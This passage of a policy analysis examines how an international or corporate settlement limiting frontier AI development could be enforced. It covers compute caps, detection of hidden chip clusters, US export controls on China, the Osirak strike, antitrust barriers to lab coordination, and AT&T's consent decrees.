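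A one-sided settlement offers no such protection. The leader's laboratories would keep finding better algorithms, and any they published or failed to protect would make the rival's hidden chips more useful. Plan A accepts some of this risk for the sake of openness. One of its authors estimates that if companies had to publish their training methods, covert projects could use about 38% of all progress in AI capabilities. Keeping the methods inside isolated laboratories would cut this to 7%, but outsiders could then learn almost nothing about whether the research was safe. The plan tries to limit the damage by slowing algorithmic progress and relying more on new data centres, which governments can guard.

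### Why knowledge resists confiscation

A restricted rival may not need the leader's discoveries, because it can make many of its own on very few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek, two openly published families of models, and worked out from the original papers how much computing power the researchers had used. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed half of the innovations. A MIRI colleague read the same data as showing that about two-thirds used less computing power than 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft.

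The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine in 2017. One H100 chip could do the same work in just over a day.

However, an idea that takes little compute to discover may take a lot to use. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classes the transformer as compute-dependent, meaning that its advantage depends on training at scale. Other innovations, such as FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of the transformer's main calculations, help even when compute is scarce. A rival with a few dozen chips could keep discovering both kinds but could benefit fully only from those that don't depend on scale.

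Barnett's figures probably understate what research requires. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and many ideas that work in small models stop working in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. The computing power behind the median innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and if that continues it will reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A cap could then slow research considerably, although researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and look for methods that need less computing power. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

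Governments can watch people as well as chips. The MIRI colleague guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped frontier work, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its present rate. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people whose work matters, which is still few enough for inspectors to interview. Interviews would become less useful as AI systems took over more of the research, because software is easier to copy and harder to find than a person. A settlement that relied on watching researchers would therefore be less effective the longer it was delayed.

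### The enforcement breaking point

As algorithms improve, a rival needs fewer chips to break the agreement, and a smaller cluster is harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten call the cluster size at which an enforcement method stops working that method's "enforcement breaking point".

To enforce the agreement, inspectors must keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. The first two tasks depend much less than the third on the size of the cluster. An inspector can watch each declared chip separately and, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole site. New chips are easier to track because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they require. A rival that makes its own chips would have to let inspectors into its factories as well.

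Finding undeclared chips is the first task to fail. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually spot it. This estimate rests on a test in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The smaller the site, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. If a rival is actively trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

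Suppose a dangerous project today would need 100,000 chips. If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 8 months, it will fall to 10,000 in about 27 months. The interval in Ho and colleagues' study runs from about 5 to 14 months per halving, and at its ends the fall would take 17 or 47 months. A project needing only 10,000 chips could fit in a site that satellites may miss. Slower algorithmic progress would delay this, which is the main practical argument for restricting research as well as chips.

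How quickly a secret training run would break the agreement also depends on how much computation the agreement allows. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training computation. The ceilings range from 10^24 operations, in MIRI's draft, to 10^27. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would pass the lowest ceiling in about three days and the highest in about eight years. A high ceiling is easier to enforce but allows much more powerful models, and better algorithms would make the permitted models more powerful every year.

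The breaking point of 10,000 is tentative because it rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may see much more than academics with commercial satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and political obstacles, which could stop inspectors well before technical limits do. They don't consider how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement at home.

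### How violations would come to light

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site, install cameras, and investigate any difference between that count and the factory's records. *Article VII* of MIRI's draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, lists further checks, such as measuring a site's power use and network traffic or rerunning a sample of its declared work to see whether the results match.

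Counting chips also helps because several modest sites might train one model together. Scher and Thiergart worry about groups of sites with around 5,000 chips each, any of which might seem harmless alone. But the largest successful run of this kind so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could gather in secret.

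People may reveal covert projects that satellites miss. Scher reviews 28 methods and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding such projects. He suggests anonymous channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. If 200 people know about a hidden cluster and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, far above the 20% in the earlier model.

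Biopreparat stayed secret for fifteen years, which is a reason not to rely on this figure. If each of its 30,000 or more employees had been even 0.01% likely to expose it in a given year, it would have had about a 5% chance of staying secret that year. Many employees may not have known the purpose of their work, and those who did could not easily leave the country or trust a foreign government to protect them. Rewards and asylum would therefore matter most in states where informants have the most to fear.

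Inspectors could also look for signs of forbidden research in organisations that have declared themselves. Scher's list includes resident auditors, like those the United States has stationed at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and AI tools that search a company's code for prohibited methods and report only what they find. Inspectors could also test a company's models for improvements that its declared work cannot explain. Many of these tools are not ready to use, and a clever developer might deceive an AI reviewer. Inspectors would need challenge inspections for undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these, but no member has ever requested one.

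No single detection method has to catch every violation. If four methods each had a 20% chance of exposing a project in a year and worked independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 59%. In practice the chance would be lower, because a government good at hiding a site from satellites would probably also be good at keeping its staff quiet.

The War on the Rocks analysis of a possible US-China agreement raises the question of whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. With 500,000 hidden chips, a rival would pass MIRI's ceiling in less than an hour and a half, too quickly for inspectors to stop it. They would have a better chance of finding the cluster while the rival was still collecting chips, which could take a year by Plan A's estimate. To use that time, they would need access to sales records and factories before the settlement took effect, when the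 rival had not yet promised anything.

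## Whether cutting a rival off makes it build its own

A leader that cannot get a rival to sign a settlement can still refuse to sell it chips or destroy what it has built. Critics say such denial backfires, because a government that loses its foreign supply will work harder to create its own. Two cases are documented well enough to examine this claim: American controls on chip exports to China since October 2022, and Israel's destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

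A government that is cut off can work harder on its own programme and still finish later. If denial makes the task three times as large and the government doubles its effort in response, the task takes one and a half times as long as it would have otherwise. Critics of denial could then correctly point to the extra effort, and supporters to the delay.

### Four years of chip controls

The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It also kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration went further and restricted exports of advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them.

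CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes a large gap in the rule. The rule restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, reduced only the data exchange speed. It turned its restricted A100 into a permitted chip, the A800, by blowing some of the tiny fuses built into its chips for switching off faulty parts. It also lightly redesigned the H100 to make the H800. Both new chips were so close to the originals that Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle the restricted ones. American officials recognised the problem by December 2022 but did not ban the two chips until October 2023.

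Nvidia then sold China the H20, which is slower than the H100 at training models but, by IFP's estimate, 20% faster at running them. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that these exports broke its rules too. At the time, three Chinese companies had about 1.3 million H20s on order. The government allowed H20 sales again a few months later, and in December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200.

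According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), H200 sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. The chips also had to undergo independent testing in the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff on their way to China.

Beijing was reluctant to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips. In January 2026 officials told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to a news report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but they held back after guidance from their government. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports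 that Chinese officials wanted to support domestic chipmakers and feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States.

American licences covered more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by the end of May, but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

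Nvidia eventually sold some licensed chips to China, reporting $2.4 billion in sales of chips from the H200's generation for the quarter ending on 25 October. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

The day before, the US Commerce Department had released its rule on rented computing power abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives such companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre later uses them to serve Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. China's commerce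 ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI uses Huawei as a proxy for China's ability to make its own AI chips and compares it with Nvidia.

| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
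| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Transistors per square millimetre in the manufacturing process used | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei nearly doubled its output in a year, yet it will supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap in practice is probably wider, because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of each chip's power unused.

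Some of this output also depends on foreign memory. The fastest AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. Half of the total will use slower memory, probably Chinese. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's computing output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

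Some of the processors in Huawei's leading chip of 2025 came from TSMC. IFP reports that Huawei bought more than two million of them through shell companies, in breach of American rules. Huawei also stockpiled about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, because the American plan to restrict this memory leaked nearly six months before the restrictions took effect in December 2024. Chips made with these parts are not evidence of self-sufficiency.

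Without EUV machines, China's main advanced chipmaker, SMIC, has to print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, which raises costs and ruins more chips. Epoch does not expect Chinese replacements for the most advanced machines to have much effect before 2030. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, according to congressional testimony by Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution, but commercial use is probably years away.

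Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said in September that the company could not meet demand for its AI chips even within China, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips at a new data centre, but Chinese laboratories still depend on Nvidia for training, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026).

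China's total supply is larger than these production figures because it also has imported chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives China a larger share, about an eighth of the world total, partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

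### A smaller gap between models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from these chip figures. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Chan told Congress in April that the gap was "several months or more". The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 cited estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but these estimates don't compare the two countries directly.

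Even a lag of seven months can hide a large difference in resources. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used for AI grows 4.6-fold a year. With the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, the combined improvement is about 13.8 times. At that rate, seven months of progress is worth

13.8^(7/12) ≈ 4.6,

so a laboratory seven months behind would need almost five times its present resources to draw level at once.

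Chan attributes the small lag to more efficient methods, smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The controls may be partly responsible for the more efficient methods. DeepSeek designed many of its methods around the H800 chip's slower connections, and those methods reduced the computing power it needed. Smuggling chips and renting them abroad get around the controls without making China self-sufficient.

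The model gap alone cannot show whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by IFP, said the company's problem was chip bans, not money. He had a commercial interest in better access, but his complaint suggests the controls slowed at least one leading laboratory.

### Did the controls speed China up?

Chan argues that they did. He says the restrictions on Huawei and the rules of 2022 and 2023 shocked the Chinese leadership into treating chips as a national emergency and trying to replace almost the whole foreign supply chain. They also gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips made up 41% in 2025. Those customers bring revenue, and engineers who have to use Huawei's chips help improve its software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global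 Compute Landscape* (2025) also links the controls to faster chip production in China, though only as a correlation.

A rise in the domestic share of China's chip market is weak evidence that cutting China off made it build more of its own chips. If Chinese companies buy 900 foreign chips and 100 domestic ones each year, and the United States then blocks 800 of the foreign ones, the domestic share rises from 10% to 50% even though China makes no more chips than before.

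China's drive also began long before October 2022. It founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 it said it wanted to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, called for China to supply 70% of its own core components and materials by 2025. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi that he was leading an effort to pass 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. The two targets measure different things, but the later date does not suggest that China was ahead of schedule.

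Supporters of the controls therefore think China would have pursued independence anyway and now has to do so with worse tools. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argues that Huawei could not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it made a hundred times as many chips. Epoch's figures show a smaller gap, with Huawei needing thirteen times its 2026 output to equal half of Nvidia's for that year, though Nvidia is growing too. CFR also calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

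Chan accepts much of this. He thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later, so he and the controls' supporters disagree mostly about the long run. CSIS, which wants to keep the controls, concedes that they can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts.

Researchers could test the argument by comparing chips with other industries in the 2015 plan, such as electric cars and robots, which American controls affected much less. If chip output stood at 1.5 times its earlier trend and the other industries at 1.2 times theirs, the controls might account for an increase of about 25%. Researchers would have to exclude chips made from stockpiled foreign parts and allow for the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the controls began, which would have raised Chinese demand for AI chips whatever the United States did. Government records would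 be better evidence, especially if they showed ministries starting projects or increasing budgets in response to particular American rules.

The reopening of H200 sales is a partial test. If the controls had only forced Chinese companies to buy inferior chips, those companies should have returned to Nvidia once they could. Some tried to, but the Chinese government restrained them. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much processing power as all the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the government was giving up a lot of computing power to protect its own industry.

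Before the controls, the same government had let Nvidia dominate the market despite its plans for independence. This suggests that the controls changed Chinese policy as well as Chinese purchases. A sceptic could reply that Beijing then had no adequate domestic chip to protect and would have favoured Huawei as soon as it had one. On the evidence so far, the controls probably increased China's effort and reduced the computing power available to it. It is still unknown whether they will also make China self-sufficient sooner.

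### The reactor at Osirak

In the mid-1970s Iraq bought a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France and began building it at the Tuwaitha nuclear complex near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) reconstructs the programme from Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists. She finds that before the strike Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had not organised a weapons programme or committed resources to one. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and Iraq would have had to divert the plutonium while French technicians and international inspectors were watching. After the strike, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium instead. The regime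 freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist it had been detaining, and he took charge of the programme. Braut-Hegghammer judges that by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons.

The best-known figures for the programme's growth come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected. He said that it grew from 400 scientists and technicians and a $400 million investment before the strike to 7,000 people and $10 billion afterwards. Hamza is a doubtful witness, because he claimed before the 2003 invasion that Iraq was still pursuing a bomb, which the Iraq Survey Group later found to be untrue. Iraq's war with Iran, which lasted for most of the 1980s, may also explain some of the growth.

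Defenders of the strike reply that it delayed Iraq's progress towards a bomb. Iraq lost a nearly finished reactor, France never replaced it, and Iraqi scientists had to learn enrichment largely from scratch. One of their main methods used giant magnets to separate uranium atoms, a slow technique that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Nearly ten years later Iraq still had not enriched enough uranium for a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the strike forced Iraq onto a harder and slower route.

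How long the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would have done without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the strike there was a 30% chance of a determined weapons programme, which would have produced a bomb in six years. The strike raises that chance to 90% but makes the programme take eleven years. The chance that Iraq has a bomb after ten years is then 30% without the strike and zero with it, but after twelve years it is 30% without the strike and 90% with it.

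On these numbers, the strike helps only if something else stops the programme during the eleven years. The 1991 war stopped Iraq's programme, but that war followed Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

### Denial without an agreement

China never promised the United States that it would stop making chips, so it can build them openly without being penalised when others notice. Cutting it off can therefore work only by making the task slower or more expensive. A settlement could also give the rival something to lose by building its own.

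Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors were already visiting its declared sites. But it had no agreement with Israel, and accepting inspection had not protected the reactor. Saddam could reasonably conclude that openness made a site easier to attack. His scientists did some of the secret enrichment work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not see. Iran has also become less open since the strikes on its nuclear sites in 2025.

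Neither country received compensation, so the two cases cannot show whether a rival that did would build its own technology anyway. The H200 sales come closest to compensation, but they were ordinary purchases with an American tariff on top. Still, Beijing's response suggests that rewarding compliance with access to the leader's technology is risky, because a rival that has lost its supply once may prefer its own inferior product to a better one that the leader can withdraw. The leader might have to offer something harder to take back, or make the offer before the rival has built an industry that wants protection.

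Stockpiling would be a problem under a settlement too. A rival negotiating a cap on chips could stockpile them during the talks, as Huawei did when it had warning of the memory controls, unless both sides agreed at the outset that everything bought after the talks began would count towards the cap.

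## When the rival is a company

Companies, unlike states, are usually subject to a court that can enforce a settlement. If the leader and the rival are companies in the same country, a judge can order the rival to close a project, fine it for disobeying and jail its directors for contempt. The judge can also enforce the leader's promises. A rival that shuts its laboratory in return for ten annual payments can sue if the payments stop, so the commitment problem is much smaller than between states.

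Compensation can also achieve more with a company than with a nation. Most shareholders want money and will sell for a high enough offer, whereas no payment makes a nation stop caring about its rank. But a company's employees can resign and start again elsewhere, and if the leader is also a company, it may not be allowed to make the deal.

These differences shrink when the companies are in different countries. An American judgment will not close a data centre in Shenzhen. The Chinese government might protect or finance the company that owns it, so a settlement with that company would in practice be a settlement with China.

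### The antitrust rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

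Safety might not be a defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials don't.

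The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, and high if they all sign a contract to stop. Each company could instead sign separately with the same auditor, which would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Commitments, notices and penalties make a pause more reliable, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

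A one-sided deal would probably look worse, because the leader would be paying a competitor to leave the market. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that paying the maker of a cheaper copy of a drug to delay its launch can violate antitrust law, even as part of a patent settlement. The leader could try to buy the rival, but the government can ask a court to block a merger that would substantially reduce competition.

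The leader could avoid most of this if the government imposed the limits, because a company that stops training to comply with a statute is not conspiring with anyone. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but sees no sign that Congress will adopt it soon.

### What the laboratories said in 2026

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits. In 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

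On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, endorsed versions of his proposal, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

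Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. The talks appeared to be about safety cooperation rather than a wider agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relayed a Bloomberg report.

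On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They would still have to show that several executives praising the same idea amounted to an agreement.

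American officials have been wary of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement on sharing cyber-threat information as a possible model, but notes that the statement may not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

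A similarly narrow bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such a slowdown needed special protection.

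### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The charter doesn't say who would judge whether a project was safety-conscious or how anyone would estimate its chance of success. It also sets no penalty for ignoring the promise. OpenAI could therefore decide that no competitor qualified, and it would have a strong commercial reason to do so. Keeping the promise might also be illegal. OpenAI could lawfully stop work on its own, but a "case-by-case agreement" with a competitor could violate the Sherman Act.

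It is unclear whether the promise still holds. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, set out the company's guiding ideas without repeating or withdrawing the promise. It says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, interpreted the promise's omission as the end of the commitment. By September, OpenAI's public policy page presented the new principles as the company's guide. A competitor would be unwise to base its plans on the older promise.

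### A laboratory turned into a product company

A government could restrict an AI company without closing it. In an example from MIRI, OpenAI stops creating more capable models and instead fits existing ones into professional work. The United States and China each place a few auditors in the company, with enough access to confirm that it is developing the products it is supposed to.

This restriction is fairly generous, because the company would keep its customers, its income and most of its staff. It would also keep nearly everything it needed to start again. If it served its customers with 100,000 H100-equivalents, those chips could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 145 days. The auditors would notice such a run at once, but separating product work from research would be harder. Adapting a model for lawyers involves some training, and a method that improves its legal reasoning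 might improve its other reasoning too.

OpenAI's prospects would depend on whether its competitors faced the same limits. Under MIRI's agreement, every laboratory would stop frontier development, so OpenAI would compete against other companies selling existing models. If OpenAI alone were restricted, its customers would leave as competitors released better models. The leader could let OpenAI sell the leader's newer models, and withdraw that right if the auditors found a violation.

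Amodei has proposed something similar for laboratories that keep working at the frontier. Independent evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, would have continuing access much like an employee's, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision, arguing that bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. The American Conservative's opinion piece *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic and that his plan would protect established companies from newcomers.

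MIRI's auditors would answer both objections better, because two competing governments would choose them and could punish any violations the auditors found. But a company would have good reason to fear for its trade secrets if some of its auditors worked for a foreign government whose companies compete with that company.

### Who could rebuild

The company itself is the easiest to watch because it has known buildings, bank accounts and directors. A court can take all of its assets, and if it is profitable, it has a lot to lose.

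A rival company's former staff have less to lose than the company does and are harder to restrain. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, Amodei was one of the people responsible for the core technology behind ChatGPT before he and several colleagues left OpenAI. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Late in 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and hurried to finish its own, releasing ChatGPT two weeks later. Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023. In about two years, the former employees had built a frontier laboratory and helped to speed up OpenAI's work.

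They did so legally, with outside investment and chips that anyone could buy. A settlement could block both, but it would be harder to stop them from working together. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that ban employees from joining or founding a competitor. It makes an exception for owners who sell their business, so a buyer could bind founders who sold their shares but not most of the engineers.

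A foreign sponsor could give former employees the money and chips they lack, and a place beyond the reach of the courts. MIRI expects that if even a few researchers moved to a country outside its agreement, they could greatly strengthen that country's programme. A member state might also cheat by moving its research there. The sponsor need not be a government. One reader asked MIRI whether a drug cartel might hire researchers who had lost their jobs, and a member of its team called this an interesting case that needed an answer.

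Under MIRI's draft, members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to do it could still face arrest. The coalition would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states. It would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit.

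Threats of arrest would do little to deter someone who never planned to return and whose new host refused to extradite them. The funded jobs look more promising. Paying 500 key researchers $2 million each would cost $1 billion a year, about a third of the price of 100,000 H100s in 2025. Even then, some would probably leave. If each had a 1% chance of accepting a foreign offer in any year, about five would leave in the first year and 48 within ten years, so it would still be necessary to deny chips to the sponsor.

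Harsh treatment of the company could increase the risk that its staff rebuild the programme elsewhere. If a court broke the company up and sold its assets, the company itself could not rebuild, but hundreds of experienced people would be looking for work at once. If it instead stayed in business selling products, with auditors in place, many of them would keep their jobs there, and someone would notice if they left.

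### AT&T's two settlements

The telephone company AT&T twice accepted limits on its business to settle cases brought by the US government. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate it from Western Electric, its equipment maker. The consent decree of 1956, a settlement with the force of a court order, let AT&T keep Western Electric but confined the company mainly to regulated telephone service and government work. AT&T also had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

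*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on AT&T's patents with those that built on similar patents owned by others. Free licensing produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier working paper (Watzinger and colleagues, 2017) put the increase at 17% and attributed it mainly to young and small companies. A likely reason telecommunications saw no effect is that AT&T still ran most of the network and bought its equipment from Western Electric, so a new equipment maker had few customers.

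The 1956 remedy spread AT&T's inventions to new companies, which was a success for a government worried about monopoly. Using it on a restricted AI laboratory might backfire, because publishing the laboratory's methods would help others take its place. Before copying the remedy, a government would have to decide whether it feared monopoly or dangerous AI more.

AT&T spent much of the next quarter-century outside the computer business. Its researchers created the Unix operating system around 1970, but the company licensed it cheaply to universities instead of selling it as an ordinary product. AT&T asked Congress and the telecommunications regulator for more freedom, and in 1980 the regulator allowed it to offer some computer services through a separate subsidiary. By then the Justice Department had sued again. In the 1982 settlement, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and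 in return the government lifted the 1956 limits on its other business. AT&T was now free to compete in computers but did not succeed. It bought the computer maker NCR in 1991, lost money and spun it off five years later.

The local companies, regrouped into seven regional firms, could not offer long-distance service, make equipment or sell information services. They asked the court for exemptions and lobbied Congress, which replaced the settlement with a new law in 1996. One of the regional firms bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

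AT&T and the regional companies tried to overturn their restrictions openly, through judges, regulators and legislators. They had little reason to rebuild in secret, because a company can't profit from selling computers or long-distance calls without its customers knowing. But a frontier AI model could be valuable to a company that used it only internally, so a restricted laboratory would have more reason to cheat.

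A company that can ask a judge to release it from its restrictions has an alternative to cheating, which few restricted states have. Only the Security Council could lift the sanctions on Iraq, and the United States had a veto there.
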